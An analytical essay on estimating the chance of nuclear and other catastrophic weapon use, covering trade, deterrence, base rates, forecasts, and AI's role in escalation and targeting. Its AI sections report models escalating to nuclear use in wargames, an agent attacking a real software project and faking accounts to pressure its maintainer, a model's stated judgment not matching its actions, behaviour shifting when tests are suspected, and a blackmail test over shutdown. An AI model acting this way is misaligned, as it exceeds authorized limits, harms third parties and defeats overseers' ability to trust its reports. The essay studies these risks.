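This episode supports the idea that trade disputes can replace military ones. Each government learned how much the other could hurt it, and both backed down without threatening force. But neither gave up the ability to hurt the other again. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that a summit in May 2026 created a US-China Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". China promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. More soybean sales would give both countries something to lose, but they would not settle the dispute over chips and rare earths. Wei (2026), a former chief economist of the Asian Development Bank, still listed a wider chip embargo and a sudden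 stop in rare-earth shipments among the dangers.

Using dependence as a threat also gives the other side a reason to become less dependent. The US government has invested in an American rare-earth producer, and China is spending heavily to make its own chips. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade between countries at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

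A country that finds other suppliers will suffer less if war comes, but it also has less reason to avoid war. Thoenig calls this a security dilemma. CSIS accepts reducing dependence on a few critical goods, but warns that cutting trade broadly would make conflict more likely. That distinction seems sensible, because a country can stockpile magnets without giving up most of its trade.

This matters most for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China could freely buy those chips, it would lose a great deal in a war that wrecked the factories. Export controls that keep the best chips from China reduce that loss, and so may remove one of its reasons not to attack. The controls may also slow China's military and AI progress, which is why Washington imposed them.

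### From fewer wars to less use of a weapon

For a weapon that states would use only in war, the effect of trade depends on two chances:

Chance of use = chance of war × chance of use if there is a war

Suppose two nuclear states have a 2 percent chance of war each year, and any war between them has a 5 percent chance of turning nuclear. The yearly chance of nuclear use is then 0.1 percent. If doubling their trade cut the chance of war by 30 percent, the chance of nuclear use would fall to 0.07 percent.

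That assumes trade does not change which wars happen. Trade might prevent wars over small stakes but not those in which a government thinks its survival is at risk. If the remaining wars had a 7 percent chance of turning nuclear, the yearly risk would be 0.098 percent, almost what it was before. There is some reason to be less pessimistic. Feng and colleagues found that trade made conflicts less intense, and Oneal and Russett found that it reduced deadly disputes more than minor ones. But a dispute counts as deadly if even one soldier dies, so the second finding is very weak evidence about nuclear war.

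Trade can still discourage escalation after a war has begun, if countries that tolerated the invasion would not tolerate a nuclear attack. If Putin thought in October 2022 that China and India would stop buying Russian oil after a nuclear attack, he had a reason to hold back that he did not have when he decided to invade.

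## Combining the factors into an estimate

Retaliation, norms and trade all bear on the same decision, so an analyst can put them on one scale. An actor uses a harmful technology when its expected gain is greater than its expected costs:

s × G > p × D + N + T

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and G is how much more success would be worth than the best the actor could get by other means. On the right, p × D is the expected retaliation, as in the simpler condition for deterrence. N is what the actor would lose by breaking the norm, and T is the value of the trade that the attack would destroy.

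The offense-defense balance mainly affects s, because a better defense makes success less likely. A better defense can also make the attack more expensive, which reduces G. Agreements have no term of their own, but they can take the weapon away, make an attack easier to trace, or raise N because the attacker would also be breaking a promise.

Propensity determines how much weight the actor gives each term. A leader who thinks nuclear weapons are immoral may give N three times as much weight as a leader who worries only about blame. A ruler who expects to die anyway gives D almost no weight. Actors in the apocalyptic residual count destruction as part of the gain.

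In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) similarly propose that a state attacks when its inclination to use nuclear weapons crosses its threshold for using them. Tensions and false alarms raise the inclination. The threshold depends on leaders' attitudes, the strength of the norm and the weapons available. Low-yield nuclear weapons may lower it, and good conventional alternatives may raise it. Nobody knows either level exactly, so an analyst can only estimate the chance that the inclination crosses the threshold.

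### Three invented cases

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. In the first column, a nuclear state considers a nuclear strike on another nuclear state. In the second, it considers one on a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. In the last, a small group considers releasing a pathogen.

| | Nuclear target | Non-nuclear target | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from success (G) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
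| Chance of success (s) | 30% | 80% | 2% |
| **Expected gain** | **30** | **80** | **2** |
| Expected retaliation (p × D) | 90% × 1,000 = 900 | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 10% × 50 = 5 |
| Breaking the norm (N) | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Lost trade (T) | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **Expected cost** | **985** | **95** | **5** |

All three actors hold back. The next table changes one number at a time and shows the new expected gain and cost.

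| Change | Nuclear target | Non-nuclear target | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is certain | 100 against 985: no attack | 100 against 95: attack | 100 against 5: attack |
| Gain triples | 90 against 985: no attack | 240 against 95: attack | 6 against 5: attack |
| No retaliation | 30 against 85: no attack | 80 against 85: no attack | 2 against 0: attack |
| No norm | 30 against 925: no attack | 80 against 35: attack | 2 against 5: no attack |
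| No trade to lose | 30 against 960: no attack | 80 against 70: attack | 2 against 5: no attack |

A government attacks the nuclear state only if several of the numbers change at once, and a single belief can change them. If the government thinks it can destroy all the enemy's missiles, it expects certain success and no retaliation, so it compares a gain of 100 with losses of 85 and attacks. If it believes that enemy missiles are already on their way, it expects to suffer the 1,000 in damage whatever it does, so retaliation is no longer a reason to wait.

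The decision about the non-nuclear country is close, so almost any factor can change it, including trade, which made no difference in the first case. Norms and trade don't restrain the small group, which holds back because it would probably fail and might get caught. If a new tool raised its chance of success to 10 percent, it would attack unless the police also raised the chance of catching it from 10 percent to more than 20 percent. A group that didn't care about punishment would attack even with a 2 percent chance of success.

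These yes-or-no answers leave out a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the analyst thinks the weight the state gives the norm in the second case could be anything from 30 to 90, all equally likely. The state attacks if that weight is below 45, which has a 25 percent chance. If such a war has a 1 percent chance of starting each year, the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 0.25 percent. The same uncertainty about the norm doesn't change the answer in the first case.

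### Counting a restraint twice, or assuming that each fails separately

Suppose 20 of the 60 points for breaking the norm represent sanctions by angry governments. Those sanctions are already included in the 25 points for lost trade. Counting them only once reduces the loss from attacking the non-nuclear country from 95 to 75, which is less than the expected gain of 80, so the forecast changes from restraint to attack.

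Fear of setting a precedent is also easy to count twice. Goddard and Larkin group it with deterrence, but others might reasonably include it among the drawbacks of breaking the norm. Either choice works if the analyst counts it only once.

Treating restraints as independent can cause a much larger error. Suppose fear of retaliation, the norm and trade each fail to restrain a leader in 10 percent of crises. If they failed independently, all three would fail in 0.1 percent of crises. But a leader about to lose power may stop caring about all of them. Suppose 5 percent of crises involve such a leader, and each restraint fails in 80 percent of those crises and about 6 percent of the rest. Each still fails in 10 percent of crises overall, but all three now fail together in about 2.6 percent, roughly 26 times as often as if they were independent.

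### What 81 years without nuclear use can support

Analysts often begin with the historical record and then adjust for the case at hand. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of an event that has not happened in N trials. It assumes that, before the first trial, every possible chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. The chance on the next trial is then:

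1 / (N + 2)

No one has used nuclear weapons in war in the 81 years since 1945, which puts the chance of use in the next year at 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. The earlier figure of 3.6 percent a year is a common upper bound at 95 percent confidence.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, point out that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. After ten quiet years, the rule gives a 33 percent chance of an event in the next ten if a trial is a decade, and 48 percent if it is a year. They recommend a formula that avoids this problem. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is:

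t / (T + t)

This also gives 1.2 percent for the next year and 11 percent for the next ten years. Including the bombings of 1945 in the record would not change the result, because Sevilla and Erdil do not count an event that the analyst chose as the start of the record.

Both formulas probably overstate the risk of rare events. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that Laplace's rule starts from a 50 percent chance in the first year, which is usually far too high, and suggests starting from how often similar events have happened. Someone who began with a chance of about 1 in 50 would now estimate 0.75 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent. About 1 percent a year is a reasonable starting estimate for nuclear use by any state against any target, but a risk three times as high is also consistent with the record.

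We also can't tell from the record what prevented nuclear use. If deterrence kept the risk at 0.2 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear attack would have been 85 percent. If the taboo kept the risk at 0.2 percent instead, the chance would have been the same, so the record gives us no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. If neither did much and the risk was 3 percent a year, the chance would have been only about 8 percent. The record is therefore evidence against the explanation that the risk was high and we were lucky, but it does not prove that a norm helped prevent nuclear use.

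In many of those years, no government had much reason to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an analyst finds six wars since 1945 in which a nuclear state could have gained from a nuclear strike on a non-nuclear enemy. If we count wars instead of years, Laplace's rule gives a 1-in-8 chance of nuclear use in the next such war. Even if the chance had been 39 percent in each war, there would have been a one-in-twenty chance that all six ended without nuclear use. So 81 years of non-use is weak evidence about what a government would do if it had a strong reason to use nuclear weapons.

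The shortage of very large wars since 1945 could be due to chance. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated the wars of 1823 to 2003 on the assumption that the risk of a large war never changed. Most of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. In this model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years, so the chance of going 81 years without one is about 60 percent.

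Small groups need a separate starting point. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used a database of past terrorism to estimate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 during the period the database covered. The estimate was 37 percent for explosives and 2.3 percent (range 0 to 8.5 percent) for chemical or biological weapons. These figures are based on past attacks, so they could greatly understate the future risk if biological weapons become easier to make.

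### How close the near misses were

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Baum and colleagues, some accounts say that the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. Others say that Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but that the submarine never came close to launching.

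In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that without people like Arkhipov and Petrov, there might already have been a global nuclear war. But Petrov's job was only to report an attack, so his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to launch.

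Chatham House concluded from declassified documents, testimony and interviews that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". It found that individuals had prevented nuclear disaster several times, often by disobeying instructions. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had almost always been careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

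Even the risk of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis is uncertain. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, accepts that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic when he put the chance of war at one in three or higher. Kennedy knew his own intentions but not the Soviet leadership's. He also didn't know that the Soviet submarine B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, so he could have underestimated some dangers and overestimated others.

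Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but do not estimate how close each one came. The overall probability of war depends heavily on those estimates. If each incident had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a war, the chance that at least one would was about 6 percent. At 1 percent each, it was 45 percent. An average of 5 percent per incident is hard to believe, because the chance of avoiding war all 60 times would then have been less than one in twenty.

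The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that secrecy makes any such list incomplete and biased, and that there were presumably more close calls than it includes. Learning of more incidents would not necessarily mean that the total risk was higher, because those incidents also ended without nuclear war. If there were 120 incidents instead of 60, the average chance of nuclear war per incident would have to be about half as large for the absence of war to be equally likely.

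Some close calls are evidence of good safeguards and others of luck. A system in which two officers check every alarm has worked when the second catches the first one's mistake, but the world was lucky if the outcome depended on which officer was on duty. To tell these cases apart, an analyst should ask what would have happened if the person who stopped the escalation had been absent.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

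Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who use past events to estimate risks will systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that observers could not have survived. A war that killed everyone, for example, would leave nobody to study it, so anyone looking back will find that no such war happened, however likely it was.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He gives the example of ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet and have reached the age of 100. If a researcher found them by looking for centenarians, the fact that none had died of a heart attack would tell us little about the diet. But if he chose them at random when they were young and all ten reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet, even though everyone in the group is a survivor in both cases.

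Thomas thinks our own survival is informative too. Suppose we start out thinking that the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent. Humanity would have a 92 percent chance of surviving 81 years at the lower risk, but less than a 2 percent chance at the higher one. Surviving 81 years should therefore make us about 98 percent confident that the risk is the lower one. This inference holds even though we could not have observed our own extinction.

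Thomas's argument seems right, but the dispute matters mainly for estimates of wars that would kill almost everyone. It has little effect on estimates of nuclear use in general, because a bomb on one city would leave nearly everyone alive to know about it, and, as *Nuclear war anthropics* points out, even a large nuclear war might leave many survivors.

### What forecasters expect

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. They also collected earlier forecasts, some of which appear below.

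| Year and forecasters | Event | Median forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 specialists | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024, 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
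| 2024, 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The forecasts of any nuclear attack are fairly close to the 1.2 percent a year from Laplace's rule. The other forecasts are lower partly because they concern much larger disasters. If the yearly chance of any nuclear attack is 1.2 percent, the 2024 experts' forecast implies that about one attack in five would lead to 10 million deaths, while the superforecasters' forecast implies about one in 24. The two groups may therefore disagree about how likely a first attack is, how likely it is to escalate, or both.

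Forecasts made during a crisis vary even more. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected several from autumn 2022. On October 4, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. On November 18, the forecasting company Good Judgment gave 5 percent. Russian troops left the city of Kherson between the two forecasts, which may explain part of the difference. No nuclear attack followed, but that doesn't show 16 percent was too high, since an event with a 16 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

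US intelligence agencies' estimate of even odds is harder still to check, because it was conditional. In the journalist Bob Woodward's account, cited in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), it applied if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew before that happened. The estimate also seems to have led Washington to warn Moscow of the consequences of a nuclear attack, so it may have made an attack less likely.

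The Carnegie Endowment study shows why experts can disagree so much. In three workshops in 2024, 36 participants considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could escalate to 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next, and could also estimate the chance of skipping stages.

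Modest disagreements about each step multiply into enormous ones. If each of the five steps has a 10 percent chance, the chance of reaching the last is 1 in 100,000, but if each has a 1 percent chance, it is 1 in 10 billion. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest estimates of an attack on a US state differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. The experts also disagreed about which stages the crisis would pass through, and their field of expertise did not explain how high or low their estimates were. When a forecast depends on a long chain of steps, an analyst should therefore report the range as well as the median.

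It also helps to check whether a survey reports probabilities or shares of respondents. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78 percent of the 447 strategists and other specialists surveyed in late 2025 expected no nuclear use within ten years, up from 52 percent a year earlier. That does not mean there is a 22 percent chance of nuclear use, because if every respondent thought the chance was 30 percent, all of them might answer that they expected none. The shares are more useful for comparing actors. For example, the share expecting Russia to use nuclear weapons fell from 26 to 15 percent, while the share expecting the United States to do so rose from 5 to 8 percent.

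Conditional forecasts are more useful for updating an estimate as events unfold. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Someone who held both views and put the overall risk at 5 percent would raise it to about 10 percent if China invaded. If 2030 passed without an invasion, they would lower it to a little over 3 percent.

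## Measuring how willing AI models are to escalate

Forecasts of nuclear use mostly concern people's decisions, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now influence those decisions. An official can ask a model to assess a crisis or list options. Companies and governments also run models as *agents*, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. A model that tends to recommend threats, or to attack whatever blocks its task, could affect whether someone uses force. An analyst therefore has to estimate how willing both leaders and models are to escalate.

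A model might be able to plan an excellent nuclear strike but never recommend one, so researchers measure ability and propensity separately. To test ability, they might tell a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds. They measure propensity by giving the model a choice and counting how often it takes the harmful option.

A test of what AI models can do can also accidentally reveal what they tend to do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that some agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

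### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In the best-known test of whether models would use nuclear weapons, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play a set of wargames (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). In each game, models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

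On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Actions at the nuclear end of the list had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe. Nine games could run for 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

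Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of the 21. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. He counted a game if either side chose "limited nuclear use", which means a tactical strike on a military target, or any option higher on the list. Two of the higher options are only threats to destroy cities, so a game could count even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Payne also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and King's College London described the figure in a press release as the share in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

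| Model | Reached nuclear use or higher | Threatened cities or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game's accident rule made its choices more severe.

Counting games rather than moves also makes nuclear use look more common than it was. Of the about 650 moves the models made, Payne counted 28 at the level of nuclear use or higher, excluding final turns. Even if every final move had also been at that level, the share would be about 11 percent.

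Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a move at any nuclear level, including signals, and less than 20 percent after nuclear use. Models de-escalated only by using less force. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly.

Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. It reached the level of nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of the eight games with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". A human leader facing defeat might reason the same way.

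The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the instructions said that the model's state or government faced destruction. The contest over minerals is better evidence of the deadline's effect, because nobody's survival was at stake, although the loser would get nothing.

### Whether the games invited escalation

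Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. Some of the instructions also pushed the models toward nuclear weapons. One scenario described an imminent enemy attack and included the line, "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but included the phrase "all options must be considered".

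A player trying to win such a game has good reason to escalate and little reason to make concessions. The 95 percent is therefore weak evidence of what the same models would advise a real government to do. Differences between the models are more informative, because they all played by the same rules. In games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 kept losing when more force might have won, so the rules did not fully determine its behavior. But there were only 21 games, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

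The models also had good reason to think they were playing a game, which can affect whether they answer at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Only one side in that game had nuclear weapons, so it did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, although the military situation was identical.

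Critics have made similar complaints about other tests of harmful behavior. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, got models to blackmail a fictional employee who planned to shut them down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the models' other options. Defenders say such tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not justify expecting the same rate of harmful behavior in ordinary use.

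### What other tests found

Two studies from 2024 had already raised concerns. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. That comparison is valuable because Payne had no human players, so we cannot tell whether people would have been more restrained under his rules.

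Later researchers made the tests more demanding. Payne's games were longer, and the models could remember an opponent's broken promises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, used real countries, asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the answers. Eight models answered separate multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no score, instead of playing a game like Payne's.

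In the questions about crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation, but also the most likely to recommend a nuclear attack.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 64 percent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' test. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of whole games and the second is a share of single answers. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from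 Payne's deadlines, his scoring, and opponents that kept escalating.

The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in at least one answer and something milder in another. An official who asked only once would not know that a second answer might be very different.

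The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or attack an average of 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. The differences may partly reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion. The models may also treat some countries as more reckless than they are, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

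A single score also cannot describe how a model responds to decisions about nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it turned down arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. All eight almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

### Advice without the power to launch

No government is publicly known to let a model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this will not change, because an enemy could try to manipulate the data a model receives and there is almost no experience of nuclear war to train it on. It also argues that political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives, or follow a model's advice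 against their own judgment. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI projects that the Chinese military had sought, none of them for making nuclear decisions.

This is a strong argument against taking Payne's games as a forecast, but a model can influence a decision without having authority over it. A leader who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch might still read options that a staff officer had drafted with one. AI Frontiers itself reports that new missiles may cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, and that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If a model helped supply those ideas, its influence would be greatest when time was shortest, because people would be less able to question it.

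A model's advice could matter even if it rarely changes a leader's decision. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of crises, and in one in ten of those, a leader who would otherwise have held back makes the threat. The model would then have caused a nuclear threat in 2 percent of crises. The one-in-ten figure is invented, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured how often people follow a model's advice.

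### Telling a model that its target is real

One of the agents in AISI's July incident ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Its task was to get protected information from a simulated network. When that failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting the code. The attack did not succeed.

AISI published a study of the incident in October. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and let it continue. In some runs, they changed the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the rate of attack. When asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed, but it still attacked when allowed to continue. In its written reasoning,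 it often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

The result varies by model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The original test ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

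These replays are a reason to be cautious about the low rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found. Jensen's team asked models what a government should do, much as AISI asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would be harmful. Mythos 5 often gave a reassuring answer that did not match what it did. A model's answers, like a government's public statements, are weaker evidence of what it is inclined to do than its actions when it has the chance.

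### Models that suspect a test

Tests are also less informative if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the safety organization Apollo Research, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of models suspecting a test rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in some experimental models. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers suppressed this suspicion and decreased when they strengthened it. In April 2026, AISI cited growing awareness of testing as one reason to treat its own results on sabotage cautiously.

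When a model often suspects it is being tested, researchers also get fewer informative runs. Suppose a model suspected a test in 960 of 1,000 runs. The other 40 would be the best evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real. Even if it did nothing harmful in those 40, its true rate of harmful behavior in such situations could be as high as 7 percent.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Hobbhahn's results suggest that it makes models behave better, in which case tests understate the danger. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 justified attacking its target by reasoning that the target was simulated. A model in a wargame might likewise launch nuclear weapons more freely because it thinks nobody will die. An analyst who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore cannot tell whether to adjust the measured rate up or down.

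A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also carry over into real situations. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. If a model can mistake a real target for a simulated one, then its belief that it was playing a game is not a sufficient reason to dismiss what it did in the game.

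Searching records for harmful acts that nobody staged avoids some of these problems. After the four incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. That suggests such incidents were rare in those records, but it does not show how often a model would attack if it had the opportunity, because nobody has counted how many of the transcripts included such an opportunity.

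## Judging whether states will hold back in using AI

An AI model's tendency to escalate a conflict matters only if governments let AI influence what their forces do, and several already have. An analyst has to forecast how much of the work of choosing and attacking targets an army will leave to software. A separate question is whether a country with a decisive lead in AI would use that lead against its rivals, and whether they would let it get that far ahead.

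### AI targeting in the war with Iran

When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one screen. An officer can select a target there, and the software suggests which unit should attack it and with what weapons. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

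Maven has included Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024. Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration announced a ban on Anthropic after a dispute over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude while it looked for a replacement, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in an army unit using Maven once did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

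It is less clear how many of the targets in Iran the software proposed. The Pentagon declined to give examples, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (DefenseScoop).

On the first day, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. The site had once belonged to a military base, and the Americans' information about it was years out of date.

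Accounts of AI's part in this have changed. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon investigation had found that heavy reliance on AI was one of several causes. According to Zee News' summary of that report, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, some staff expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence, hours of work were reduced to minutes, and nobody from the teams responsible for protecting civilians reviewed the site. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

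These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the records, and others then assumed the software would catch such failures. But by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings, so the best evidence of AI's role comes from anonymous officials.

Faster targeting can also increase harm to civilians even if it makes each strike more accurate. Suppose an army without targeting software makes 100 strikes a day and hits the wrong place in 2 percent of them. With the software, it makes 1,000 strikes a day and the error rate falls to 1 percent. The army can truthfully say that it has halved its error rate, but it now hits ten wrong places a day instead of two.

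The error rate may not fall at all. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm.

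### Weapons that choose their own targets

Maven recommends targets, and an officer decides whether to strike. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when.

Reports conflict on whether any army has used autonomous weapons to kill. Activists say drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, though not widely (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Experts quoted by the German news agency DPA say there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use (International Business Times UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). Drones with some automatic functions are common in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

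Most of the restraints on nuclear weapons have little bearing on whether a government lets software pick targets. An enemy retaliates because it was bombed, however the target was chosen, so deterrence gives the government no particular reason to keep a human in charge. The risk of losing trade doesn't either. The remaining restraints are law, the norm against letting machines decide whom to kill, and the weapons' unreliability.

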